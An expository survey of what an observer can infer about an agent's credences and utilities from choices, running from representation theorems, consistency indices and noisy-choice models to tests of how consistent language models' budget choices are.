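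Choices would also leave open whether the credences are probabilities. *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (Zynda 2000) points out that preferences that fit SEU also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume the SEU model. In its example, an agent's degree of belief is b = 9P + 1, which runs from 1 for what she thinks impossible to 10 for what she is certain of. To choose, she subtracts 1 from her degree of belief in each state, multiplies by the utility of the outcome and adds up the results. If the walker in the umbrella example had a credence of 0.6 in rain, her new degrees of belief are 6.4 in rain and 4.6 in dry weather. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10, taking the umbrella scores 5.4 × 5 + 3.6 × 5 = 45 and leaving it scores 3.6 × 10 = 36. The original scores were 5 and 4. Every act's score is multiplied by nine in this way, so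 her preferences stay the same.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, use a more extreme function, 1/(1 − P) − 2, which turns a probability of 0 into −1, 0.5 into 0, 0.99 into 98 and certainty into infinity. The resulting values violate every axiom of probability but keep events in the same order. They use the function against an argument by the philosopher David Christensen, who held that an agent ought to prefer a bet on A to the same bet on B if she is more confident of A, and concluded that someone with Savage-style preferences ought to have probabilistic credences. But the transformed degrees of belief satisfy his requirement just as well.

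More choices can distinguish agents who follow some rival rules from SEU maximizers. Suppose an agent's credence in rain is 0.8, but in her decisions she treats a probability of 0.8 as 0.6 and one of 0.2 as 0.4, as someone who overrates unlikely events might. If she values a mug half as much as a teapot, she makes the same choices among the nine acts as an SEU maximizer with a credence of 0.6. An SEU maximizer who makes those choices must have a credence in rain between 0.5 and 0.667. But if she can choose between a teapot if it rains and a lottery with a 70% chance of a teapot, she will bet on rain, which no SEU maximizer with a credence below 0.667 would do. More choices can't distinguish Carol or Zynda's agent from an SEU maximizer, because their rules rank every pair of acts the same way SEU does.

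Zynda's agent might just have ordinary credences written in unusual units. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft that extends his example, examines when two representations are different ways of saying the same thing. On Zynda's proposal, as Meacham and Weisberg describe it, the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those that all the representations of her preferences share. So it can be a fact that she thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that her credence in rain is 0.6.

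Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much. If only the order is real, we cannot say that someone thinks rain *much* more likely than snow, or that one person is more confident of rain than another. Such differences seem to matter, for instance because people hesitate longer between two bets that they think almost equally likely to win. A defender of Zynda could use comparisons with coin tosses to recover part of what is lost. If an agent thinks rain as likely as getting one of 600 sequences out of 1,024 equally likely ones, and snow as likely as getting one of six, then she thinks rain a hundred times as likely as snow, and all the representations that preserve the order of these events agree on this. But this defence works only if the agent compares the weather with a great many sequences, and it does not distinguish Ann from Beth and Carol. Those three disagree about whether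 rain is more likely than a coin landing heads.

### Redescribing the outcomes

We have assumed that the observer knows which outcomes the agent is choosing between. John Broome shows in *Weighing Goods* (1991) how much depends on this assumption. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay when he could be in the mountains.

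These preferences form a cycle if staying at home is a single outcome. If we distinguish staying at home after turning down Rome from staying at home after turning down the mountains, Maurice has a consistent ranking:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

The same move explains the common choices between gambles on a hundred tickets. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $2,400 has 0.96 and $2,500 has 1. In the second choice, the gamble's expected utility is higher than the alternative's by 0.33 × 1 − 0.34 × 0.96 = 0.0036. In the first choice, someone who gambles and draws ticket 1 wins nothing after giving up a certain $2,400. If winning nothing with this regret has a utility of −0.5, the gamble's 0.0036 advantage falls by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the certain $2,400 is better.

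We can explain any choices if we include the whole menu in the description of each outcome. No outcome then appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. We can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent picks from each menu and 0 to everything she rejects.

Meacham and Weisberg describe shoppers who will cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We can say that these shoppers enjoy bargains and that a larger percentage off is a better bargain. But Meacham and Weisberg argue that if we count every impulse and bias as something the agent wants, utility becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and it is trivial to say that people maximize it.

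Broome distinguishes two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home is not cowardly, or if cowardice gives Maurice no reason to avoid it, then staying at home counts as one outcome and his preferences are irrational. Under this rule an agent can again fail a test, but the observer needs a view on which preferences are rational before she can say whether the agent's choices are rational. Two observers who disagree about whether regret matters will reach different verdicts on the same choices.

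An observer who wants to avoid that judgment can fix the descriptions before seeing the choices. But if she fixes them too coarsely, she will call an agent inconsistent when he is only responding to something she overlooked. If she later adds a feature such as cowardice, she can require that it help explain other choices too. If Maurice really cares about cowardice, he should also be reluctant to turn down a parachute jump. She cannot test the new ranking directly, because nobody can offer him a choice between staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains.

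### A hidden pair or an indeterminate agent?

Even after the observer has fixed the outcomes and assumed the SEU model, many credence–utility pairs may remain. On the most natural view, one of them is the agent's own, but we can't tell which from her choices. Meacham and Weisberg use a story about Sherlock Holmes to argue that an agent's preferences need not match her credences and utilities. A blow to the head gives Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now thinks a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler and wants to endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem would ascribe to him the credences and utilities he had before the blow.

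Meacham and Weisberg argue that doubting Holmes could be in such a state assumes a law connecting beliefs, desires and preferences, which the theorem does not supply. They also note that beliefs are connected to fear, anger, memory and perception as well as to choice. If Beth really has a credence of 0.8 in rain, she should be more surprised than Ann when the day stays dry, and she should say that rain is likely when asked. These responses would be evidence of a difference between them that their choices between acts do not reveal.

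The view is less convincing for small differences in credence. It's hard to think of any reaction that would distinguish a credence of 0.7 from one of 0.7001. If nothing about the agent makes one of these numbers correct, it is better to say that her credence is indeterminate between them than that she has an exact credence that nobody can discover.

Isaac Levi extended this idea well beyond small differences. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he allows a rational agent to have unresolved conflicts in her beliefs and her values, which he represents with sets of probability functions and sets of utility functions. An option is open to her if it has the highest expected utility under at least one permitted combination. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (1995), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane start from preferences and drop the requirement that the agent can compare every two acts.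 They show that her preferences then correspond to a set of expected utilities. With further axioms about state-independence, they obtain a set of credence–utility pairs whose utilities are almost state-independent. She prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every pair in the set.

Such a set can look just like an identified set but means something different. If all we know is that an agent's credence in rain is between 0.4 and 0.7, we don't know whether a bet on rain is better for her than the same bet on dry weather. If her credence is itself indeterminate between 0.4 and 0.7, neither bet is better for her, nor are they exactly equal.

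Forced choices obscure this difference. Suppose the indeterminate agent values money in proportion to its amount and has to choose between £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry. If she picks rain, an observer who assumes a single credence concludes that it is at least 0.5, although her set also includes credences from 0.4 to 0.5. Now suppose we raise one of the prizes to £10.50. An agent with a single credence who picks £10 if it rains over £10.50 if it stays dry must have a credence in rain of at least 0.512, while one who picks £10 if it stays dry over £10.50 if it rains must have a credence in rain of at most 0.488. An indeterminate agent may make both choices, since each is best under some credence in her set. But if she always resolves such conflicts in favour of rain, her choices will look like those of an agent with a single credence. To tell the two agents apart, the observer would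 have to let her decline to choose or say that she cannot compare the bets.

### Interpreting the agent charitably

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asks how an interpreter who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what he believes and desires, and what his words mean. Two of his principles bear on choices. Under the rationalization principle, the interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. Under the principle of charity, she should ascribe those he ought to have, given his evidence and upbringing. Lewis regards these principles as part of our concept of a person, helping to define what beliefs and desires are, rather than as clues to facts that hold independently of them. He is confident that if two quite different interpretations satisfied every principle perfectly, we must have overlooked a principle.

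Charity adds information that choices do not provide. Suppose Ann and Beth have both seen a trustworthy forecast that gives a 50% chance of rain. A credence of 0.5 is then the reasonable one, and we have no reason to think that prizes matter four times as much to either of them in dry weather, so Lewis's principles favour Ann's pair for both women. Now suppose the forecast said 80%. Charity about their beliefs favours Beth's credence, but that credence requires odd utilities, and charity about their desires favours Ann's utilities. Carol's pair has a reasonable credence and reasonable utilities but requires a peculiar way of deciding. To choose among the three, the interpreter has to weigh one kind of oddity against another, and Lewis gives no formula for doing so.

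Charity can also mislead an interpreter. Some people distrust good forecasts, and an interpreter who assumes that they don't will ascribe strange desires to them instead. If there is a fact about what Holmes believes after the blow to his head, a charitable interpreter may well get it wrong. Lewis could answer that a good interpreter would consider Holmes's evidence, speech and feelings as well as his preferences, but he would then be conceding that choices between acts do not settle what Holmes believes.

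### Is the simplest explanation enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the observer cannot avoid judgments about what is reasonable by preferring the simplest explanation of the agent's behaviour. They describe an agent by a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy (a complete plan of action). The planner contains all the agent's biases and errors. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so she has nothing more to learn from the agent's behaviour.

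Their first result is that every reward function fits every policy. Whatever the agent does and whatever we suppose she wants, some planner leads from one to the other, if only a planner that ignores the rewards and produces her policy regardless. To rule out such explanations, the observer might favour planner–reward pairs with the shortest description, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. But three odd pairs have very short descriptions, given the policy:

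- a planner that always produces this policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimizes immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else.

Applying a pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy, so any pair that fits the policy must contain enough information to generate it. A short extra program can then turn the policy into any of the three odd pairs, which means they are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The second odd pair also uses the trick that made Maurice's choices consistent, taken to its limit.

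Reversing a pair also adds little to the length of its description. Suppose the walker gives utilities of 0, −5 and −10 to being wet, encumbered and free, and always picks the act with the *lowest* SEU. With a credence of 0.6 in rain, taking the umbrella scores −5 and leaving it scores −4, so she takes it. She always chooses as an ordinary SEU maximizer with utilities of 0, 5 and 10 would, and a program needs only two extra minus signs to describe her.

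*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares this with physics. If a rival to general relativity makes the same predictions, no data will change the relative probability of the two theories, but this hardly matters because we can use either one to predict. It does matter with preferences, because someone who wants to help the walker and accepts the reversed utilities will try to get her wet.

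Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their results depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the intuitively correct pair has the shortest description. They also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the odd ones. Such a pair would have to specify, for instance, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and how much it affects what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational, which people disagree about. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked subjects which choices were rational in Allais's gambles, the subjects disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

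Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the conjecture in a 2019 online reply. He argued that, by similar reasoning, simplicity could not help us find the laws of physics, since we could always replace the laws with a list of events. The shortest description of the universe probably uses the laws, and the shortest description of a person's behaviour may likewise use her actual desires and biases. If so, the reasonable pair is about as simple as any other.

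This would defeat the conjecture, but the odd pairs would still be at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Whether that is enough to dismiss them depends on how many extra bits they need. In the usual way of turning description length into probability, each extra bit halves the probability, so a pair that needs 20 more bits is about a million times less likely. That penalty might be enough to rule out the planner that ignores all rewards, but it is weaker for the reversed walker, because two minus signs may take only a few bits.

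Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what agents are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational, and that she cannot learn these from behaviour alone. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and infer that people must share such assumptions. They hope that a few modest assumptions would let an observer learn the rest from data, and mention a method that starts with a nearly rational planner and adapts it to fit the agent's mistakes. The SEU model is a much stronger assumption of the same kind. It excludes the reversed walker because she minimizes SEU, and Carol because she weights the states improperly. To exclude Beth, the observer must also assume that the value of a prize does not depend on the weather.

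## What can be inferred when choices are inconsistent or random?

Assuming that an agent maximizes SEU narrows down her credences and utilities only if some pair of them fits all her choices. A single mistake can leave the identified set empty, even if her other choices are consistent, and the observer then learns nothing about what she believes or wants. To learn something, the observer must either loosen the standard of fit until some pair meets it or add a model of the agent's mistakes.

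### Shrinking the budgets

The shopper who violated GARP bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), paying 10 each time when the other bundle cost 8. Suppose she reveals a preference for her purchase only over bundles that would have cost at most a fraction e of what she spent, and a strict preference only over those that would have cost less than that fraction. With e = 0.9, the cut-off is 9 and the contradiction remains. With e = 0.8, the cut-off is 8, neither preference is strict, and the contradiction disappears. The *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) is the upper limit of the fractions at which the purchases pass this weakened test, so hers is 0.8. Purchases sometimes fail at the limit itself.

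Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, state the matching version of the Afriat inequalities:

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − e pₜ·xₜ).

For the shopper, e = 0.8 turns these into u₂ ≤ u₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂, so a utility function fits only if it makes the two bundles equally good. If we lower e to 0.7, either bundle may be better. Relaxing the test lets some utility functions fit, but the more the observer relaxes it, the less she can infer about what the shopper prefers.

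Many studies describe a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of one's income. Polisson and Quah give a more careful reading. Under some utility function, the shopper could never have saved more than about 20% on a purchase and been just as well off. Under every utility function, there is at least one purchase on which she could have saved about that much. For example, the function

U(r, b) = min{r + 2b, 2r + b}

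gives both bundles a utility of 8. When she paid 10 for (2, 4), she could have had the same utility by buying (4, 2) for 8. Nothing cheaper would have done, because at those prices a bundle costs r + 2b, and its utility is never higher than that.

### What the CCEI misses

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste can't be defined without some measure of welfare, and no utility function fits these choices. He endorses the careful wording but doubts that it supports what most studies say. In a scaled-up version of his example, Dora buys (4, 8) at prices (1, 2) and (10, 0) at prices (2, 1), spending 20 each time. The other bundle would have cost 10 on the first occasion and 16 on the second. Breaking a cycle requires removing only one link, and the weaker link here is the second, so Dora's CCEI is also 16/20 = 0.8. But if she had bought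 both bundles at the second prices, she would have paid 36 instead of 40. If she had bought each bundle at the prices she faced when buying the other, she would have paid 26, a saving of 35%.

The *money pump index*, which Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed in 2011, measures this last saving. A trader could buy (10, 0) for 10 at the first prices and sell it to Dora for 20 at the second. He could also buy (4, 8) for 16 at the second prices and sell it to her for 20 at the first. He would make 14 on sales of 40, so the index for this cycle is 35%. From the other shopper he would make 4 on sales of 20, which gives an index of 20%. The amount is easy to interpret as money, and it depends on every link in the cycle rather than just the weakest.

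Neither measure shows how often an agent is inconsistent. Echenique describes Alice and Bob, who each have two personalities, one that spends 10% of the budget on the first good and 90% on the second, and one that does the reverse. Alice changes personality in only one period out of ten, while Bob alternates. At Echenique's prices, both have a CCEI of 0.8. The *Houtman–Maks index* distinguishes them because it counts the largest group of choices that are consistent with each other, which is nine out of ten for Alice and five out of ten for Bob. We can drop Alice's one odd purchase and study the rest, but Bob's choices split into two equally large consistent halves that support opposite conclusions.

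The Houtman–Maks index also works for forced choices without prices, where there is no budget to shrink. But dropping a choice may not settle the agent's ranking. If someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, dropping any one of the three choices makes the other two consistent, but which drink is ranked first depends on which choice we drop.

Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that no index of consistency with GARP can both give a perfect score to exactly the right data sets and change gradually with the data. In their example, a shopper buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. The other bundle would have cost 9 on the first occasion and exactly 12 on the second, so she violates GARP. Her CCEI is still a perfect 1, because shrinking the budgets by any amount removes the tie, while her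 money pump index is 12.5%. If she had bought about three grams less rice and seven grams more beans the first time, her first bundle would have cost 12.01 at the second prices. She would then satisfy GARP, and her money pump index would drop to zero. Andrews shows that an observer designing a test can avoid this problem by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, because exact ties then almost never occur.

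Lanier and Quah also propose a way to compare bundles when no utility function fits perfectly. One bundle is *robustly preferred* to another if, for some utility function, every function that fits at least as well ranks the first bundle at least as high as the second. When Dora bought (4, 8), she could have had (10, 0) for half the money, so any utility function that fits with e above 0.5 must rank (4, 8) higher. Some functions fit with e just below 0.8, so we can conclude that she prefers (4, 8) to (10, 0) despite the contradiction in her choices. Dora has no best-fitting utility function, however, because functions can fit with e arbitrarily close to 0.8 but none reaches it. Lanier and Quah find that there is normally no best-fitting function under the CCEI and several similar measures.

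### Distance from SEU

The CCEI does not detect the violation by the investor who bought (5, 1) at prices (1.2, 1) and (3, 4) at prices (1, 1). She satisfies GARP, so her CCEI is 1, but she violates SARSEU. Echenique, Imai and Saito explain in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021, published 2023) why shrinking budgets is the wrong repair. Expected utility with concave utility concerns the rate at which an investor trades money in one state for money in another, which depends on relative prices, not on the size of her budget.

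Echenique and colleagues instead let the investor's credences vary from purchase to purchase and measure how much they must vary to explain her choices. Her first purchase makes sense only if her odds on state 1 are at least 1.2 to 1, and her second only if they are at most even. If she knows that the states are equally likely, her odds for the first purchase must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.2. The *perturbation index* e* is the smallest such factor minus one, so hers is 0.2. Echenique and colleagues prove that the index is the same if we suppose instead that she misperceived the prices, or that her utilities varied between states and purchases.

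They calculated e* for three large experiments in which subjects divided money between two equally likely states. Only five of 3,724 subjects fitted expected utility exactly. Among the others, the median e* ranged from 2.1 to 2.7 across the experiments, so the typical subject's odds would have to be wrong by a factor of three or more somewhere. Many subjects with a CCEI of 1 had a large e*. However, one extreme choice can determine a subject's e*. In one experiment, 172 subjects had an e* of 3.59 because of the same budget, in which one claim cost 4.6 times as much as the other.

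Andrews's graded version of SARSEU changes the payoffs instead. The original axiom compares pairs in which the left-hand payoff is larger, and the graded version requires that payoff to still be larger after we multiply it by e. The index E is the largest e at which the data pass. The investor's violation paired 5 with 3 and 4 with 1. At e = 0.6, the 5 shrinks to 3 and no longer exceeds the payoff beside it. Her other violation paired 5 with 1 and 4 with 3 and already disappears at e = 0.75, so E is 0.6.

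The two indices can disagree sharply. If the investor had bought (3.02, 1) and (3, 3.01) at the same prices, e* would still be 0.2, because it depends only on the prices and the order of the payoffs. But E would rise to about 0.99, because tiny changes to her purchases would remove the violation. E is more relevant if an observer suspects that the investor made small mistakes in her purchases, and e* if the observer suspects that her credences drift.

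### How hard was the test to pass?

A good score is weak evidence for the theory if almost any agent would get one. The *power* of a test is the probability that an agent who does not fit the theory fails the test. Suppose we ask an agent to choose from each of the ten pairs of five options. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of them have no cycles, one for each ranking of the options. An agent who answers at random therefore passes with probability 120/1,024, or 11.7%, so the test's power against random answers is 88.3%.

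Relaxing the test greatly reduces this power. A further 480 patterns fit some ranking if we ignore one answer, so if the observer accepts a Houtman–Maks score of nine out of ten, the random agent passes 59% of the time.

Completely random answers are easier to detect than occasional mistakes. An agent who has a ranking but answers each question wrongly one time in ten passes the strict test 55% of the time. In more than a third of those cases, she has made at least one mistake and the observer infers the wrong ranking, because reversing a choice between two neighbouring options in her ranking does not create a cycle. Larger mistakes are easier to catch. If she picks her worst option over her best and answers everything else correctly, that answer is the only one the observer can drop to make the rest consistent.

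A budget line contains infinitely many possible choices, so we cannot count patterns. Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers simulate consumers who pick points at random on each budget line and record how many violate GARP. On the shopper's two budgets, one in nine of these simulated consumers would violate it, so the test's power is 11%. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) describes a later version by James Andreoni and colleagues that draws from the choices subjects actually made, which is more realistic than picking points at random from the budget line.

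Bronars's method can also miss differences between designs. Echenique describes a consumer who spends 98% of her budget on the second of three goods in one period and 98% on the third in the next. If the good she favours is expensive each time and the one she favours in the other period is cheap, her CCEI is about 0.2. If we change only the second period's prices, so that the first good is the cheap one, she satisfies GARP. Someone who chooses at random is equally likely to violate GARP under either design, because relabelling the goods turns one design into the other.

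Gauthier and colleagues ask instead how many choices are needed to detect any consumer whose demand is a given distance from rational. They assume that purchases change with prices at no more than a known rate. If a consumer faces enough randomly drawn budgets, every such pattern of demand that fits her purchases must be close to her real one, so if her real pattern is far from rational, no such rational pattern will fit. In their simulations, detecting small departures from utility maximization required many observations, while tests of expected utility needed far fewer. The theorem offers little practical guidance unless the observer knows how quickly purchases can change, which is usually as uncertain as the preferences.

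### From choices to frequencies

The alternative to relaxing the test is to suppose that the agent has a fixed credence and utility but does not always choose the better option. In the *softmax choice model*, also known as the logit model, she picks a over b with probability

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / [exp(βU(a)) + exp(βU(b))],

where U is the SEU of each option and β is her *sensitivity*. If β is near zero, she picks almost at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the better option. Taking logarithms of the odds gives

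log[P(a)/P(b)] = β[U(a) − U(b)].

Every answer has some probability under this model, so no finite set of answers can refute it outright. An unexpected answer makes some pairs of credence and utility less likely than others, but it does not rule out every pair.

Under this formula, choice frequencies let the observer infer only the product of the sensitivity β and the difference in utility. If we double every utility and halve β, all the probabilities stay the same. An agent who picks a teapot over nothing 95% of the time may care a lot about teapots, or she may care less and choose more carefully.

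Setting the utility of nothing at 0 and of the teapot at 1 removes this freedom for a single agent. Her log odds of picking the teapot over nothing are then β, which is about 3. If she picks a mug over nothing 77% of the time, the log odds are 1.2, and the mug's utility is 1.2/3 = 0.4. Previously, we could infer only the order of the prizes from forced choices between sure prizes. The extra information comes entirely from the assumption that utility differences determine the frequencies. We can partly test that assumption, because it requires the log odds to add up. She should pick the teapot over the mug with log odds of 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, or 86% of the time. Someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, each nine times out of ten, fits the model very poorly, because the three log odds would have to sum to zero.

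Credences raise the same difficulty. Suppose an agent can bet on rain or on dry weather, wins a teapot if she is right, and bets on rain 65% of the time. The log odds of her betting on rain are about 0.6 and equal β(2p − 1), where p is her credence in rain. This fits p = 0.6 with β = 3, but also p = 0.8 with β = 1. If her choices between a teapot and nothing show that β = 3, we can infer that p = 0.6 only if β is the same for bets. Bets may be harder to evaluate, and if β is 1 for them, her credence is 0.8. Even when β is known to be 3 for bets, a hundred repetitions give a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the frequency, so p could be anything from 0.54 to 0.68.

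Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, note that if β may vary freely from one menu to the next, choice frequencies reveal only that the option picked more than half the time is the better one. The observer is then left with the ordinary inequalities, with majority choices in place of single ones.

### A warning about risk attitudes

Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, warn that softmax and similar models can mislead an observer who wants to measure attitudes to risk. Economists often assume that the utility of an amount x is x^(1 − ω)/(1 − ω), where a higher ω means more risk aversion. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in the working-paper version, consider a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 10% and $1 otherwise. An agent who never makes mistakes takes the gamble if ω is below 0.19. With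 β = 1, the softmax model implies these frequencies:

| ω | chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

Above ω = 0.75, more risk-averse agents take the gamble *more* often, because a higher ω brings the utilities of $1, $5 and $60 closer together. With β fixed, the probability of taking the gamble then approaches 50%. An agent who takes the gamble 33% of the time could have an ω of 2 or of about 0.32. The model also cannot describe someone who takes it only 5% of the time unless β changes.

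Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this problem arises for every pair of gambles that such utility functions order by risk, in any model that, like softmax, adds independent random errors with the same distribution to the utilities. They recommend making ω random instead, so that the agent draws a slightly different level of risk aversion for each choice and then chooses without error. The probability of taking the gamble then always falls as her typical ω rises. In data from 253 subjects, the usual method gave an average ω of 0.66, and theirs gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

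Estimating each person's noise separately does not solve the problem. Sung and Wincelberg describe two people, one with ω of 0.8 and the other with ω of 0.3 and noisier choices. Given a choice between $10 for certain and an equal chance of $4 or $16, the model implies that the more risk-averse person chooses the certain amount 65% of the time and the other 62%. If all the amounts are tripled, the figures become 69% and 74%, so the less risk-averse person now chooses the certain amount more often. Sung and Wincelberg prove that for this family of utility functions some such reversal occurs whatever form each person's noise takes, and they propose other families that avoid it. They also point out that if ω is made random, a risk-averse agent never chooses a gamble over its average payoff for certain, so researchers usually have to add a second source of error.

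*Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) accepts the criticism but suggests that its standard may be too strict. Even without noise, a more risk-averse person does not always have a stronger preference for the safer of two gambles, measured by what she would pay to swap one for the other. If people make fewer mistakes when their preferences are stronger, we should expect some reversals.

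### What an even split can mean

Suppose we repeatedly offer an agent a mug or a scarf, and she picks each about half the time. She may be indifferent, she may be unable to compare them, perhaps because of unresolved conflicts in her values, or she may prefer one but choose so noisily that the preference hardly shows. If she is forced to choose, her answers look the same in all three cases.

Adding a small bonus to one option helps to separate them. These are the frequencies with which an agent would pick the first option in each pair, if she tosses a mental coin whenever she has no preference:

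| | mug or scarf | mug and 50p, or scarf | mug and 50p, or mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| indifferent | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| unable to compare | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| noisy | 50% | 55% | 55% |

The 50p breaks a tie between equally good options but does not settle the choice for someone who cannot compare mugs with scarves. The noisy agent here follows the softmax model, and the 50p adds 0.2 to her log odds in either choice. Without the last column, she would look much like the agent who can't compare the two goods.

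The agent who cannot compare the mug with the scarf will eventually choose the mug over the scarf, and the scarf over the mug plus 50p. An inconsistency index would count this as a mistake, although her own preferences permitted each choice.

The table assumes that noise is the same for every pair. But a mug with 50p is obviously better than a mug alone, so even a noisy agent might always choose it while choosing inconsistently between a mug and a scarf. She would then give nearly the same answers as the agent who cannot compare the mug and the scarf. Larger bonuses provide some further evidence. Suppose the agent whose credence in rain is indeterminate between 0.4 and 0.7 can bet on £10 if it rains or some other amount if it stays dry. If she values money in proportion to its amount, neither bet is better for her when the other amount is between £6.67 and £23.33, and her choices could stay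 evenly split across that range. An agent with a single credence of 0.5 should favour one bet as soon as the amount differs from £10. But if her noise can vary between questions, she might favour it only 51% of the time, and no finite number of repetitions can completely rule out such a slight preference.

Repeating identical questions gives a separate estimate of noise. An agent who errs independently one time in ten will change her answer on 18% of repeats, since her answer changes only when exactly one of the two is an error. She should fail the strict test with five options 45% of the time. If she fails much more often, or produces the same cycle every time she is asked, noise of that size does not explain her inconsistency. The estimate will be too low if she remembers her earlier answers and repeats them.

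An agent with no preference may also fail to split her choices evenly. If she always takes the option listed first, her answers may look like a firm preference. The observer can detect this by asking each question in both orders. Suppose an agent picks the mug over the scarf 80% of the time when the mug is listed first and 40% when it is listed second. If being listed first adds a fixed amount to an option's log odds, averaging the mug's log odds across the two orders cancels this effect, and she would pick the mug about 62% of the time without it. If she takes the first option every time in both orders, her answers give no evidence of which item she prefers.

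## How consistent are the choices of language models?

The tests described so far assume that all the choices come from one agent, whose credences and utilities stay the same from question to question. An observer of a language model, unlike an observer of a person, has to decide which answers to count as one agent's. Her decision affects how consistent the agent appears.

### Which answers belong to one agent?

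A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its *weights*, a large set of numbers fixed during training, determine how likely each token is to come next, given the text so far. Researchers often ask each question in a new conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier answers. The conversations then share only the weights and any instructions the researchers repeat. To treat the answers as one agent's, the researchers have to assume that the shared weights and instructions are enough to give every conversation the same credences and utilities. They could instead ask all the questions in one conversation, but then the model might be consistent only because it copied the pattern of its earlier answers.

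Several other things can change the answers. Companies release new versions of a model under similar names, so researchers need to record exactly which one they used. The instructions may assign a role, such as financial adviser. The wording of a question or the order of its options may differ. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can also often set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token.

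Combining a model's answers from different settings can make it look inconsistent even if it is consistent within each setting. Suppose a model ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice when it plays an office worker, but ranks juice above tea and tea above coffee when it plays a nutritionist. If we ask the office worker to choose between tea and coffee and between coffee and juice, and ask the nutritionist to choose between juice and tea, we get tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, which is a cycle. Andrews therefore recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role.

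He is stricter about wording, and counts it as a violation if a model answers the same problem differently when the words change. An observer could avoid such violations by treating each wording as a separate agent, but then she could learn nothing about one wording from the utilities she inferred from another. In the extreme case, every prompt would be its own agent and no two answers could conflict. Similarly, Maurice's holiday choices could not conflict when the description of each outcome included the whole menu.

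### Dividing a budget

Economists began by giving language models the same budget problems that they give people. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on two-good budgets involving risk, time, sharing with others and food. According to Andrews, the model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four domains, where 1 means that the index detects no violation of GARP. Chen and colleagues found that the model scored higher than human subjects in a parallel experiment. Its scores hardly changed when the researchers varied the randomness of its answers or gave it an age and gender, but did depend on the phrasing of the questions.

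A simple rule can produce such a high score. A model that always spent its whole budget on the first good listed would score a perfect 1, because its choices would match those of a shopper who cares almost only about that good. To distinguish this rule from a preference for that good, the observer has to change the order in which the goods are listed. A model that spent half its budget on each good, whatever the prices, would also score 1.

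The comparison with people depends on the design too. Andrews notes that the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and suggests that GARP may be more demanding in richer settings. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) report in *GARP-EFM* that the 154 people in the experiment on ambiguity aversion, who faced 50 budgets with three goods, had an average CCEI of only 0.870. We can't conclude that GPT-3.5 was more consistent than these people, because its test was easier.

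GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the risk and sharing tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 25 budgets per run. These models are no longer current either, so we can't assume their budget test results apply to their successors.

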